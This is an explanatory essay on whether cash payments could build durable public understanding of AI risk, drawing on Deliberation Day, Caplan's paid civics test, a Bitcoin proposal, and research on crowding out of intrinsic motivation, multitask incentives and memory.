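# Can cash incentives build durable public understanding of AI risk?

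## The proposal to pay citizens to learn, and what success would mean

Since the early 2000s, a few legal scholars, political scientists and economists have proposed paying citizens to learn about public questions. Some proposals would pay anyone who attends a day of discussion, while others would pay only people who score well on a test. Most of these writers had elections in mind, but at least one person has applied the idea to AI risk, meaning the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from fraud and job loss to people losing control over advanced systems. Cash can probably get people to take a test, but it is much less clear whether they would still know anything useful once the payments ended, or judge public questions any better.

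The proposals about voting start from the fact that one ballot almost never decides a national election. A voter who spends twenty evenings reading about tax policy gets the same government as a neighbour who spends none. Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin, in *Deliberation Day* (2004), contrast this with buying a car, where a careless buyer may end up with a lemon. They add that public spirit does not help much, since caring about the country's future does not make a single vote more decisive. Economists call the result rational ignorance and have a formal account of it. The law professor Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *NYU Democracy Project Article on How to Strengthen Democracy by Empowering People* (2026), adds that voters have little reason to be fair-minded about the information they do pick up.

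Surveys support at least the claim that voters are poorly informed. Ackerman and Fishkin report that just before the 2000 US presidential election, Harvard's Shorenstein Center asked voters about twelve policy positions of George W. Bush and Al Gore. On average, 38% identified the candidate's position correctly, 16% got it wrong and 46% said they did not know. Given how many answers were wrong, a third or more of the correct ones were probably guesses.

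The reasoning also applies to AI risk, but more to some risks than others. Someone who learns to recognise a cloned voice on the phone benefits personally, but someone who spends a month studying whether advanced AI could escape human control gets almost no personal benefit, because one informed citizen does not change a country's AI policy. The case for payment is therefore strongest for the more distant and disputed risks, but it is probably also hardest to write a fair test on those.

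### Who has proposed paying, and for what

Ackerman, a Yale law professor, and Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist, want a two-day national holiday two weeks before major elections, with half the country taking part each day while the other half works. Registered voters would meet near their homes, in groups of fifteen and assemblies of 500, and each would receive $150 for the day. Their article in The American Prospect describes a day that opens with a televised debate between the presidential candidates. Each small group then spends an hour working out which questions the candidates left unanswered and takes them to the assembly, where local party representatives reply. After lunch, everyone repeats these steps. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation methods, the foreman of each group signs the participants' certificates at 5 p.m.

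The terms have changed. Their 2002 article, also called "Deliberation Day", put the event one week before the election and paid the $150 only to people who then voted. In a later essay, *Reviving Democratic Citizenship?*, Ackerman likens the stipend to pay for jury service and estimates that running the sites would cost about $2 billion if 50 to 70 million people came. Stipends of $150 for that many people would add $7.5 to $10.5 billion. No country has held a Deliberation Day. Ackerman and Fishkin base their case on Deliberative Polls, weekend meetings of a few hundred randomly selected citizens.

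The economist Bryan Caplan proposed paying for results instead. In an October 2013 post on the economics site Econlib, he argued that students learn little from civics lessons and soon forget it, and proposed replacing the lessons with an annual Voter Achievement Test on politics, economics and policy. Any citizen could take the test for free at a testing centre. A score of 90% or more would earn $1,000, 80 to 89% would earn $500, 70 to 79% would earn $100, and anything lower would earn nothing. People could study however they liked, and because they could retake the test every year for the same prizes, they would have a reason to keep their knowledge up.

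Because the payments come in bands, raising a score from 89% to 90% earns $500, while raising it from 40% to 65% earns nothing. A well-read retiree who would score 92% today collects $1,000 without studying, and a person who starts far behind may sensibly decide not to try. Readers on Econlib disagreed about who would benefit. Some expected the money to go to the educated and well-off. One replied that a fixed sum means much more to a poor household, so poorer people would have a stronger motive to study. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how far below 70% most people start and how fast they can learn.

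Somin takes the optimistic side of that argument. In a 2013 reply to Caplan on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, he expected the prizes to narrow the knowledge gap between rich and poor voters. He also liked that the test would be voluntary and that nobody would lose the vote for failing it, unlike the literacy tests that American states once used to keep people from voting. Somin had suggested a looser version of the scheme in his book *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, in which the government would pay voters who do well on tests of political knowledge. But he has never fully endorsed the idea. On the blog Balkinization (2013), he called himself "pessimistic about its feasibility", and his main worry is that officials would write the questions to suit their own party. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Solutions to the Problem of Political Ignorance* (2022), he was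 somewhat more favorable, concluding that the idea "deserves serious consideration". He still prefers "foot voting", in which people choose where to live or what to buy and so bear the results of their choices.

Some versions also make payment depend on voting. The 2002 form of Deliberation Day did, and one of Caplan's readers suggested paying the prize only to those who then vote. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should we pay citizens to vote?*, Somin is open to paying people to vote if the payment comes with a fair knowledge test, since paying for turnout alone might bring in voters who know even less. Turnout is easy to count, but it doesn't measure learning.

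The proposal to pay people to learn about AI risk comes from one person, who writes under the name Krantz. *This is a solution to alignment*, a question Krantz posted on a prediction market (a site where users bet on future events), proposes paying 2 Bitcoin to anyone who demonstrates "a proper understanding" of the AI situation. That means understanding well the risks and what a person can do about them, roughly as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sees them. A public ledger would record each demonstration and check that a human made it. Krantz wants the system to grow until anyone can pay anyone else to learn anything.

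No institution backs the proposal. Krantz, a semi-retired casino director who has promoted the idea since 2010, is seeking a grant on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, and describes himself there as "completely alone." Some commenters on the prediction market questioned parts of the proposal. One asked what would stop a person from claiming the prize repeatedly, and Krantz agreed that checking identity is critical. Another thought that $40 for watching a short video and showing that you understood it would be a good start. A third asked why Coca-Cola wouldn't outbid educators for young people's time. Krantz answered that an advertiser has only a few facts to teach, while a general education contains a great many, so learners could earn more from education in total. He may be right about the total, but his answer doesn't show that anyone would pay for the education.

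*Which proposition will be denied by ChatGPT?* also sets out Krantz's argument, in numbered steps. It starts from the premise that people have an incentive to show they understand something if they can earn a substantial reward for it. Krantz infers that a reward can therefore give people an incentive to understand the problem of aligning AI with human aims. In the last step, a majority who understood the risks would vote for representatives who prevent the scaling of AI. The first inference holds only if people cannot earn the reward without understanding. The last step assumes that everyone who understands the risks will reach the same political conclusion, which is a claim about AI policy and has little to do with learning.

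### What the money might buy

People who argue about these schemes often conflate outcomes that can occur separately. The simplest is attendance, which Deliberation Day would pay for directly. A signed certificate is good evidence that somebody was in the room. Caplan would pay for a passing score, and so, more or less, would Krantz. A passing score shows that a person gave enough right answers on one occasion. That person may have understood the material, crammed the night before, or found a list of the answers. Using such a list is gaming, which means earning the reward without doing the learning it was meant to pay for.

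Durable understanding has no standard definition. A workable one is knowledge that a person can still use on new, unannounced questions at least six months after the last payment. Suppose a course teaches that chatbots sometimes state false things with confidence, and pays people for repeating that sentence on the final quiz. Six months later, someone asks one of them, without warning, whether to rely on a chatbot's summary of a tenancy law. If that person sees the problem and can say how to check the summary, the understanding has lasted. Even a perfect record on Caplan's test would not show whether understanding is durable in this sense, because the test is repeated every year and the payments never stop. That might not matter to a government willing to pay forever, but it should matter to anyone planning a single campaign about AI risk.

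Success could also mean better civic judgment, the ability to weigh evidence, trade-offs and opposing arguments on a public question, whatever conclusion one reaches. Two people who can each explain the strongest reasons for and against halting the most advanced AI research would both have succeeded by this measure, even if they voted differently. Taking part in a discussion does not automatically improve civic judgment. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes how 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in like-minded groups, with liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. The main effect was to make their views more extreme. Ackerman and Fishkin's design differs because it has rival parties answer questions, but the result is still a reason not to treat attendance as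 evidence of civic judgment.

Greater worry about AI is not one of these outcomes. Grading a programme by how alarmed its graduates are would measure persuasion rather than understanding. A frightening film can raise worry in an afternoon without teaching anything, and a good course might leave someone more worried about fraud and less worried about something else.

Governments that already reward AI learning tend to track outcomes other than understanding of AI risk. Malta's *AI for All* offers a free twelve-month subscription to an AI platform to residents who complete three course modules. Singapore has a similar offer for people who join eligible training, and its Ministry of Manpower will assess the scheme by take-up, usage and attitudes (Human Resources Online, 2026). Those measures are reasonable for a scheme meant to get people using AI, but they would not show whether anyone understood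 its risks.

### How a trial would tell, and why none has

Economists distinguish input incentives, which reward an activity such as reading, attending or finishing a lesson, from output incentives, which reward a result such as a test score. Deliberation Day uses input incentives, and the Voter Achievement Test uses output incentives. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study in which adults taught themselves how large language models work, used both. It paid participants $50 for completing the study and another $150 if they scored in the top 10% on the final exam. If everyone had an equal chance of winning it, the bonus was worth an average of $15 per person, but a confident student would have valued it at far more and a struggling one at close to zero.

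To find out what a payment does, researchers need a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to the offer or to a comparison group, so that later differences can be attributed to the offer. They usually report the effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, so they can compare results across different tests. In an invented example, a thousand adults receive the same lessons on AI risk, and a coin toss decides which of them can also earn money for a good score. On a quiz marked out of 100, the unpaid group averages 50 with an SD of 20, and the paid group averages 58. The effect is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4 SD, which means the average person in the paid group scores higher than about 66 of every 100 people in the unpaid group. Six months after the last payment, both groups answer new questions, and the unpaid group averages 50 and the paid group 52. The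 effect has shrunk to 0.1 SD, which puts the average paid person ahead of only 54 in 100, so researchers who relied on the first quiz alone would have called the scheme a success.

Even the 8-point figure may partly reflect test effort, meaning how hard people try while answering, rather than what they know.

Nobody appears to have run such a trial on AI risk. A renewed search of the American Economic Association's trial registry, research preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found none. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* comes closest in subject. Its participants studied on their own, then took an exam of 28 multiple-choice questions on language models. But they all had the same offer of money, so the study cannot separate the effect of the pay from that of the studying. The test also reused several questions from an earlier exam.

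Two other projects test incentives but don't cover AI risk. *Causal Literacy*, a registered trial, assigns people to a $5 or a $0.50 incentive and measures how well they reason about cause and effect. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, due to finish on December 18, 2026, adds training and then incentives for students who use AI while learning about economics. *Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, a conference paper from April 2026, is closer to the civic side of the proposal. Its survey experiment with 2,000 American adults tests whether AI literacy makes people more likely to take part in AI policy. AI literacy broadly means knowing what AI systems do, how to use them and where they fail. The paper's outline doesn't mention paying people to learn.

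The evidence therefore has to come from related cases, each of which tests only some of the steps between paying people and improving their judgment. School trials have measured whether payments raise pupils' scores, sometimes with a follow-up after the payments stopped. Psychologists have observed what people do with a puzzle once they are no longer paid for it. In a few experiments, researchers have paid adults to follow the news. These are probably the closest match, since the adults had no teacher and no exam to pass. AI risk differs from all of these because the facts change quickly and experts dispute many of the conclusions, so the correct answers to a test one year may be a poor guide to what a well-informed person should say the next.

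## What theories of incentives, motivation and memory predict

The formal account of rational ignorance comes from Downs's *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). Downs started from the rule that people should gather information as long as the next piece is worth more to them than the time it takes. Since a single vote is so unlikely to change the result, even a little time is more than the information is worth to most voters.

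He allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy being informed, expect a very close election, or want to sway their neighbours' votes or lobby the government. Lobbyists can gain a lot from what they know because so few of them work on any one policy. Everyone also picks up some information without trying, from the radio on the way to work or small talk with friends.

A simple inequality captures the argument and leaves room for a payment. A citizen studies if

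pB + v + w ≥ c

where p is the chance that one person decides the outcome, B is the benefit of the better outcome, v is the person's interest in the subject, w is the payment, and c is the cost of studying, mostly time.

A hypothetical citizen is considering a short course on AI risk. She has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding national policy, and the better policy would be worth $100,000 to her, so pB is one cent. She finds the subject mildly interesting, so v is $5. Without payment, the course is worth $5.01 to her but would take up time she values at $40, so a payment of about $35 would make up the difference.

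The one cent depends on her counting only her own benefit. Suppose she also cares about her compatriots, and the better policy would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. B is then $10 billion and pB is $1,000, so she should study without being paid. Ackerman and Fishkin are right that public spirit doesn't make a vote more decisive, but it can make B much larger. Still, studying is worth the full $1,000 only if it would switch her vote from the worse policy to the better one, and she may doubt that it would on a question as disputed as AI risk.

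Downs also considered whether the state could require people to be informed, as it makes everyone pay for national defence. He thought it could not, because it is hard to measure how well informed someone is, nobody agrees on how much of what each citizen should know, and people would resent the interference. Offering a voluntary payment mostly removes the last objection but not the other two, so anyone who pays people to learn about AI risk still has to decide what counts as having learned it.

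### What happens if payment changes the interest itself

So far, v has stayed at $5 whatever the sponsor does. Now suppose that the offer of money eliminates the citizen's interest. With a payment of $35, her reasons to study are worth $35.01, which is less than the $40 cost, so she declines. The sponsor has to offer about $40 to get her to study. She then studies for as long as the scheme runs and stops when it ends, because her remaining motivation is worth only one cent.

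She would not have taken the course before the scheme either, so the sponsor has lost only the extra $5 on the course. The harm is that she stops doing small things she used to do for free. Before the scheme, she would read a magazine article about AI that took $4 worth of her time, because she found it interesting enough to be worth $5 to her, but afterwards she skips it.

People who were already studying have more interest to lose. Suppose that, among 100 citizens, ten have an interest in the course worth $45 and ninety have an interest worth $5. Without payment, only the first ten take it. If a sponsor offers everyone $40, all 100 take it, at a total cost of $4,000, including $400 for the ten who would have come anyway. If payment then stops, the number who return the following year depends on what has happened to their interest. If it is unchanged, the same ten come back, and if payment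 has destroyed it, nobody does. If taking the course has raised the interest of twenty newcomers to $45 and harmed nobody's, thirty come back.

### Why payment might weaken interest

*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a chapter on the early experiments in this field, defines intrinsic motivation as acting out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity rather than for a reward. The best-known explanation of why a reward might reduce it is cognitive evaluation theory, which Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) apply to schooling in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*. People like to feel competent and to feel that they chose what they are doing. Edward Deci, quoted in Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), writes that every reward has "a controlling aspect and an informational aspect". If people mainly feel the control, they come to see the activity as something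 they do for the money, and they lose interest. If they mainly learn from the reward that they are getting better at the activity, their interest can grow.

The theory therefore doesn't imply that all payments are harmful. A scheme that pays $10 after each lesson and explains what the learner got right gives the learner a good deal of information about their competence. Caplan's $1,000 for a score of 90% also gives people some information about their competence, but that information is unwelcome to anyone who studied hard and scored 68%. The theory is hard to apply when designing a scheme because one payment usually has both aspects, and it is difficult to predict which people will notice more.

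The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have a different explanation, which doesn't require people to dislike being controlled. In their model, a sponsor knows how unpleasant a task is, while the person who might do it has only a rough idea. If θ is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the person and b is the bonus for succeeding, the person takes on the task when θ(V + b) is at least as large as the unpleasantness they expect. The bonus makes success worth more, but it also makes people wonder why the sponsor needs to pay, so they expect the task to be more unpleasant.

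Suppose a woman is sure to finish a course if she takes it, and finishing is worth $35 to her. She thinks the course is equally likely to be lively, which would cost her $10 of effort, or dull, which would cost her $50. Her expected cost is $30, so she would take it unpaid. Then a sponsor offers her $20, and she concludes that the course must be dull. She still signs up, because the payment raises her total benefit to $55. But when the sponsor offers a second course without payment, she expects it to be dull too and declines, because $50 is more than $35.

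Bénabou and Tirole prove a general version of this. Larger bonuses produce more effort while they last, but sponsors offer larger bonuses for worse tasks, so people who get a larger bonus think less of the task. They use the example of Tom Sawyer, who got other boys to give him their belongings for the chance to whitewash a fence.

One objection is that the woman will find out whether the course is dull by taking it. Bénabou and Tirole reply that some people will be too discouraged to start, and that some benefits of a task only become clear much later. The second reply applies fairly well to AI risk, since people may not learn for years whether it was worth knowing about. The first is weaker for a scheme that pays enough to get nearly everyone to start.

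The result also depends on two conditions. The sponsor must know something that the learner doesn't, and must be more inclined to pay when the task is unattractive or the learner is weak. Otherwise a bonus may encourage the learner. For instance, if only talented people can learn a subject by practising it, an offer of payment suggests that the sponsor thinks the person is talented. Bénabou and Tirole also make an exception for rewards that weren't promised beforehand, which can show that the sponsor valued the work. This is of limited use for a public programme, because people can't be recruited by a reward they don't know about, and they will be less surprised by a second one.

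In this model, participants who know the offer was assigned at random learn little about the subject from the offer, so a trial could miss a loss of interest that would appear if a government paid everyone. Comparing existing schemes without random assignment can also mislead. Sponsors pay most where people are least willing, which can make payment look useless or harmful even when it works.

Bénabou and Tirole's later paper, *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), assumes that people act from a mixture of real concern, desire for money and desire for a good image. Onlookers see the act but not the motive. If a woman spends her Saturday at an unpaid citizens' meeting on AI, she is probably public-spirited. If everyone there gets $50, she may just want the money. Suppose she values the good opinion of others at $20, and a $10 payment cuts that to $5. She gains $10 but loses $15, so she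 has $5 less reason to go and may stay at home. A $50 payment would more than make up for the loss, so in this model small payments can be worse than none, while very large ones work.

This effect can occur even without onlookers. People remember what they did but forget exactly why, so they also judge their own character by their past acts, and payment makes those acts less clear evidence of it.

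It is unclear which of the two models suits a scheme on AI risk, because studying AI risk is partly education and partly a civic act. Bénabou and Tirole say the first model fits education well but not voting, where no sponsor knows more than the voter about what the act is like. A private online quiz is probably closer to education, and a day of public discussion closer to voting.

### Why payment might strengthen interest

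People are often wrong about what they will like. Someone who has never read about how AI systems fail may expect to get $5 worth of enjoyment from the subject, try it because of a payment, and find that they get $45 worth. The payment then only has to cover the first attempt. This works only for people who underestimated the subject, and if the course is dull, they will find that out too.

Study can also become a habit. Each session can make the next one more attractive or easier, because the learner already knows the vocabulary and no longer has to decide each week whether to bother. Suppose a weekly reading takes time worth $8 to the learner, v starts at $5, and each session adds $1 to v. After three paid sessions, v is $8 and the learner continues without pay. For the $40 course, the same process would take 35 sessions. If habits form at all like this, a sponsor should pay for short,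 frequent tasks rather than a single yearly exam. An experiment in Beijing tested something similar by temporarily encouraging university students to read uncensored foreign news.

People can come to expect the payment instead of forming a reading habit. Bénabou and Tirole describe a ratchet effect, in which someone rewarded once for a task expects a reward every time the task comes up, perhaps in growing amounts. Until the sponsor stops paying, it can't tell who has formed the habit and who is reading for the weekly $8.

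### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Even if interest survives, people may study the wrong things. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom examined jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Holmstrom and Milgrom show under what conditions the critics are right.

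If we ignore errors in the test, their formula sets the best bonus equal to the value of an extra hour on the measured part minus the value of any unmeasured work that hour displaces. Suppose an hour spent learning AI terms is worth $10 to the public, an hour spent weighing arguments about AI policy is worth $20, and each extra hour on terms displaces half an hour of weighing arguments. The best bonus for knowing the terms is then $10 minus $10, or zero, even though knowing the terms is useful.

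Learning the terms may also make the arguments easier to follow. If each hour on terms leads people to spend an extra half-hour on the arguments, the best bonus doubles to $20. The best bonus therefore depends heavily on how people prepare for the test. Learning what it means for an AI system to pursue the wrong goal probably helps a person follow an argument about losing control of AI, but memorising which of four definitions is correct probably doesn't, and it takes time they could spend on the arguments.

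Scores can correlate highly with knowledge even when preparing for the test teaches little that lasts. In the education policy magazine Education Next, an article on Holmstrom's work describes schools that all spend three weeks on test preparation. The better schools still get better scores, so the test appears to be working, but every pupil has lost three weeks to exercises that build few lasting skills.

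Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a flat wage can be better than any bonus when the unmeasured part of a job is essential. This is an argument for Deliberation Day's $150 over Caplan's prizes. But they assume that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. A citizen with no interest in the subject would take the $150 and ignore the discussion.

### What people remember

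The inequality only covers whether a person studies. Whether they still know anything six months later also depends on how they study, and the obvious way to prepare for a paid exam is poorly suited to long-term retention.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it for four five-minute periods. Another read it for one period, then spent three writing down everything they could recall, without being told what they had missed. A third group had three periods of reading and one of recall. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later, and the other half a week later.

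| How they studied | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read did best at first and worst a week later. They had read the passage about 14 times, against 3.4 times for those who mostly practised recall, and they were the most confident that they would remember it. The difference between one and three recall periods could be due to chance, so most of the benefit may come from the first. An earlier experiment with 120 students found the same reversal. Students who reread the passage scored 81% after five minutes, against 75% for those who practised recall, but after a week they scored 42% against 56%.

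These results are encouraging for schemes that use tests, because taking a test is itself a good way to learn. They are less encouraging for a scheme that pays on one announced date, because an exam held the day after a weekend of rereading would reward the study method that does worst later on. The experiments are also weak evidence about durable understanding, since they tested recall of facts about sea otters after a week, rather than the ability to use an idea on a new question after six months.

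Research on spacing covers longer periods. In *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) found 317 experiments on whether to study in one block or several, but very few tested people more than a week later. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) therefore ran a much longer experiment online. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as that Rudyard Kipling invented snow golf, and had them review the facts once, after a gap of between three minutes and 105 days. For a test 350 days after the review, the best of these gaps was 21 days. People who waited that long recalled 77% more than those who reviewed immediately, for the same amount of review. In a smaller laboratory study by the same team, with a final test after six months, the best gap was one month.

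Students don't space their work like this on their own. Lindsey and colleagues (2014) report that pupils whose software let them choose which chapter to study concentrated on the next quiz. According to Roediger and Karpicke's 2006 review, frequent tests help because students then study throughout a course instead of leaving it all until a few exams. A sponsor could therefore divide one $40 prize into four $10 payments for short quizzes a few weeks apart. But paying people repeatedly gives them more chances to feel controlled or to get used to being paid.

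### How the predictions differ

Nearly all of these theories predict that a large enough payment will get more people to study while it lasts, so seeing that happen wouldn't help much in deciding which theory is right. Their predictions differ on what people do after the payment ends. The table compares people who were offered payment with similar people who never were.

| If this is the main effect | While the money lasts | After it stops |
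|---|---|---|
| Interest doesn't change | More study | The same amount of study |
| Payment feels like control | More study, less enjoyment | Less study, mostly among people who were keen before |
| Payment suggests a dull subject | More study | Less study, mostly among people new to the subject |
| Payment spoils a good image | Less study if the payment is small and others can see | Mostly a return to normal |
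| People come to like the subject, or form a habit | More study | More study, mostly among people who had never tried it |

The effects can also cancel out. A scheme that puts off ten enthusiasts and wins over ten newcomers would show no change on average, so a trial should measure people's interest before it begins.

The multitask argument is about what people learn, so a trial has to include questions the sponsor didn't pay for. If paid learners know more definitions than unpaid learners but are worse at weighing an unfamiliar argument, the payment has shifted effort away from judgment. If they do better at both, the two kinds of learning support each other.

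Motivation and memory can also diverge. A well-spaced course could leave people remembering what it taught well but not wanting to read any more about AI. Six months later, they would do well on questions about the course and badly on questions about later events, so a follow-up test on AI risk needs both kinds of question.

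## Experiments on whether payment weakens interest or civic duty

Crowding out occurs when payment reduces people's interest in an activity or their sense of duty to do it. To test for it, researchers usually choose an activity that people already enjoy, pay some of them to do it, and then stop paying. They then let everyone choose whether to continue or do something else, and compare the people they paid with those they never paid.

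The psychologist Edward Deci published the first experiments of this kind in 1971. In one of them, 24 students came to three sessions to solve puzzles by building shapes from blocks. In the second session, half of them could earn $1 for each of four puzzles they finished in time. During every session Deci left the room for eight minutes, and the students could keep working on the puzzles or pick up a magazine. The paid students spent about 50 seconds less of this free time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. With only twelve students in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

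Another of Deci's experiments was even smaller, with eight participants who wrote headlines for a student newspaper, and he measured their speed but not the quality of the headlines (Huffman and Bognanno, 2018, *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*). When he gave students praise instead of money, their interest tended to rise.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) observed nursery school children and kept only about half of them, those who had shown the most interest in new drawing materials, according to the review *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*. They promised some of these children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, against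 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got a surprise. Since the certificate was the same, the promise seems to have reduced the children's interest. The result applies to children who were already keen on drawing, because the experimenters had left out the others.

### What the experiments show together

Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Most of the experimenters measured what people chose to do afterwards, and many also asked how interesting the activity was. The table gives the averages that Deci and colleagues reported in 2001 from the same review, alongside averages from Lehtivuori's *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023), a dissertation covering 142 laboratory experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, and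 a minus sign means that rewarded people did less of the activity, or liked it less, than unrewarded people. Brackets mark averages that could be due to chance.

| Reward | Free choice (2001) | Free choice (2023) | Stated interest (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Surprise reward | (+0.01) | (−0.04) | (+0.05) |
| Promised, but not for doing the task | (−0.14) | (+0.10) | (+0.21) |
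| Promised for taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| Promised for finishing | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| Promised for doing well | −0.28 | −0.24 | (−0.01) |

Paying for attendance, as Deliberation Day would, falls in the fourth row, and paying for a score falls in the last. Both seem to risk weakening interest among people who already enjoy the subject.

The danger is probably smaller for adults. When the reward was for taking part, the average effect was −0.43 among children and −0.21 among college students. Most of the early evidence about lasting harm also comes from children. Deci and colleagues grouped those experiments by how long the researchers waited before measuring free choice, and found effects between −0.40 and −0.53 in every group, including the one with a wait of at least a week. A week is long enough to rule out simple tiredness as the explanation, but far shorter than six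 months.

The −0.28 average for rewarding people for doing well comes mostly from experiments in which everybody got the full reward, as if they had all done well. In six cases some participants got less than the maximum, and the average effect was −0.88, the largest in the review. Caplan's Voter Achievement Test would resemble those six cases, since anyone who scored below 70% would get nothing. However, the comparison groups in those experiments heard nothing about how they had done. In three other experiments, the unpaid participants also learned that they had done badly, and the reward then made no clear difference. Learning that they had done badly may therefore have reduced people's interest more than the money did. If so, an unpaid test on AI risk that told people they had failed could do much the same harm.

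### Why the reviewers disagreed

Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed about 100 of these experiments in 1994 and concluded that teachers had no reason to avoid rewards. *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) defends that conclusion against three critical replies. The only harmful arrangement they found was a tangible reward promised to people regardless of how well they did. Even then, they argue, people liked the activity as much as before and spent only slightly less free time on it. A teacher could avoid the problem by rewarding good work instead. Robert Eisenberger and Cameron wrote the same year that the supposed harm was largely a myth.

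The two camps reviewed mostly the same experiments but disagree because they combined them differently. Cameron and Pierce put interesting and dull tasks together. Deci, Koestner and Ryan left dull tasks out of their main analysis, reasoning that a person with no interest has none to lose. They separately analyzed eleven experiments that had used both kinds of task. Rewards reduced later free choice by 0.68 standard deviations on the interesting tasks and raised it by 0.18 on the dull ones, though the increase could be due to chance. Averaging the two figures gives −0.25, which understates the reduction on interesting tasks and hides the possible increase on dull ones. Leaving out dull tasks makes sense for a study of what happens to interest. But a government that offers money to the whole public would need both figures, because it would reach many people who find AI risk dull.

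Cameron and Pierce also disagreed with Deci and colleagues about whether to average praise with other rewards. Cameron and Pierce first averaged the effects of all rewards, including praise, and the benefits of praise offset some of the harm from prizes and money. Deci and colleagues call such an average meaningless because it depends on how many experiments of each kind exist. Cameron and Pierce answer that popular writers were telling parents and teachers that rewards in general do harm, so the general claim needed checking. The combined average is a fair reply to those writers, but it doesn't help a sponsor decide whether to pay cash.

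The rest of the dispute is about how to classify experiments and which results to include. In one experiment, participants could win up to $2 depending on how fast they correctly assembled puzzles. Cameron and Pierce counted this as a reward for finishing, while Deci, Koestner and Ryan counted it as a reward for doing well. Cameron and Pierce also included some measurements taken while the reward was still available, and they excluded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with about 4% in the later review. Cameron and Pierce complained that another team's analysis, which had found harm from rewards for doing well, had put six of its seven experiments in the wrong category.

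By 2001 the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggested. In a meta-analysis that year, Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They found that tangible rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks if people expected the rewards and they were only loosely tied to performance, while rewards for dull tasks increased later free choice. Both sides would therefore expect that paying enthusiasts just to turn up would reduce their interest. They still disagreed about paying people for doing well, and Lehtivuori's figures don't settle the question. In those experiments, people who earned a reward for doing well later chose the activity less often than unrewarded people did, but rated it slightly more interesting (+0.11). If payment had simply reduced their interest, their ratings should have been lower too.

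### Larger experiments and longer follow-ups

The economists Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce doubted the experiments themselves. For *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, they reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and then ran their own. Esteves-Sorenson explains the results in an interview with Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. The typical sample in the earlier tests was 15 people. Even if that means 15 in each group, researchers could confidently tell a difference from chance only if it reached about 0.75 standard deviations, which is more than any average in the table. Small samples can make a whole literature lean one way if journals mostly publish striking results, though not by themselves. When a group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies, only 36 of the results held up. Deci, Koestner and Ryan had partly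 guarded against selective publication by including unpublished dissertations.

They also object to what the earlier researchers measured. Someone who spends less time on puzzles after payment stops may solve just as many because they have become faster. This looks like harm if researchers measure only time, but like improvement if they measure puzzles solved per minute. None of the 100-odd tests reported time, output and productivity together.

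In one experiment, researchers recruited volunteers to taste and rate cookies for no reward except more cookies, so the volunteers probably liked the task. They didn't know they were in an academic study. Some were told at the start of the first session that they would get 75 cents for each cookie they rated, and at the start of the second that the payment had ended. While they were being paid, they rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29% faster. In the second session, they still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid group and spent slightly less time, though the difference in time could have been chance. Payment also did no harm in a third group, whose members knew from the start that it would cover only the first session.

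The surprised group's ratings did seem to get sloppier in the second session. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce treat this evidence as speculative, but suspect people were retaliating for losing pay they had come to expect. If so, a sponsor could avoid some of the damage by announcing at the start when payments will end.

The experiment is a better guide to paid work than to reading about AI. An employer cares how many cookies somebody rates in an hour, while a sponsor who hopes people will keep following AI after a course cares mainly whether they choose to spend any time on it, which the older free-choice tests measured. The criticism of small samples still applies to AI learning, but the criticism about time has less force.

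Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky tested how long the drop lasts, in experiments Urminsky describes in an essay for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Nearly 1,100 people repeatedly chose between a 30-second maths problem and a 30-second video. They made eight choices without pay, then ten in which half the participants could earn 5 cents per correct answer, then twelve more without pay. On the first choice after the money stopped, people who had been paid picked maths much less often than those who had never had the offer. The gap was smaller on the second choice and had almost disappeared by the third, about a minute and a half later. A few choices after that, the group that had been paid was doing more maths than the other group.

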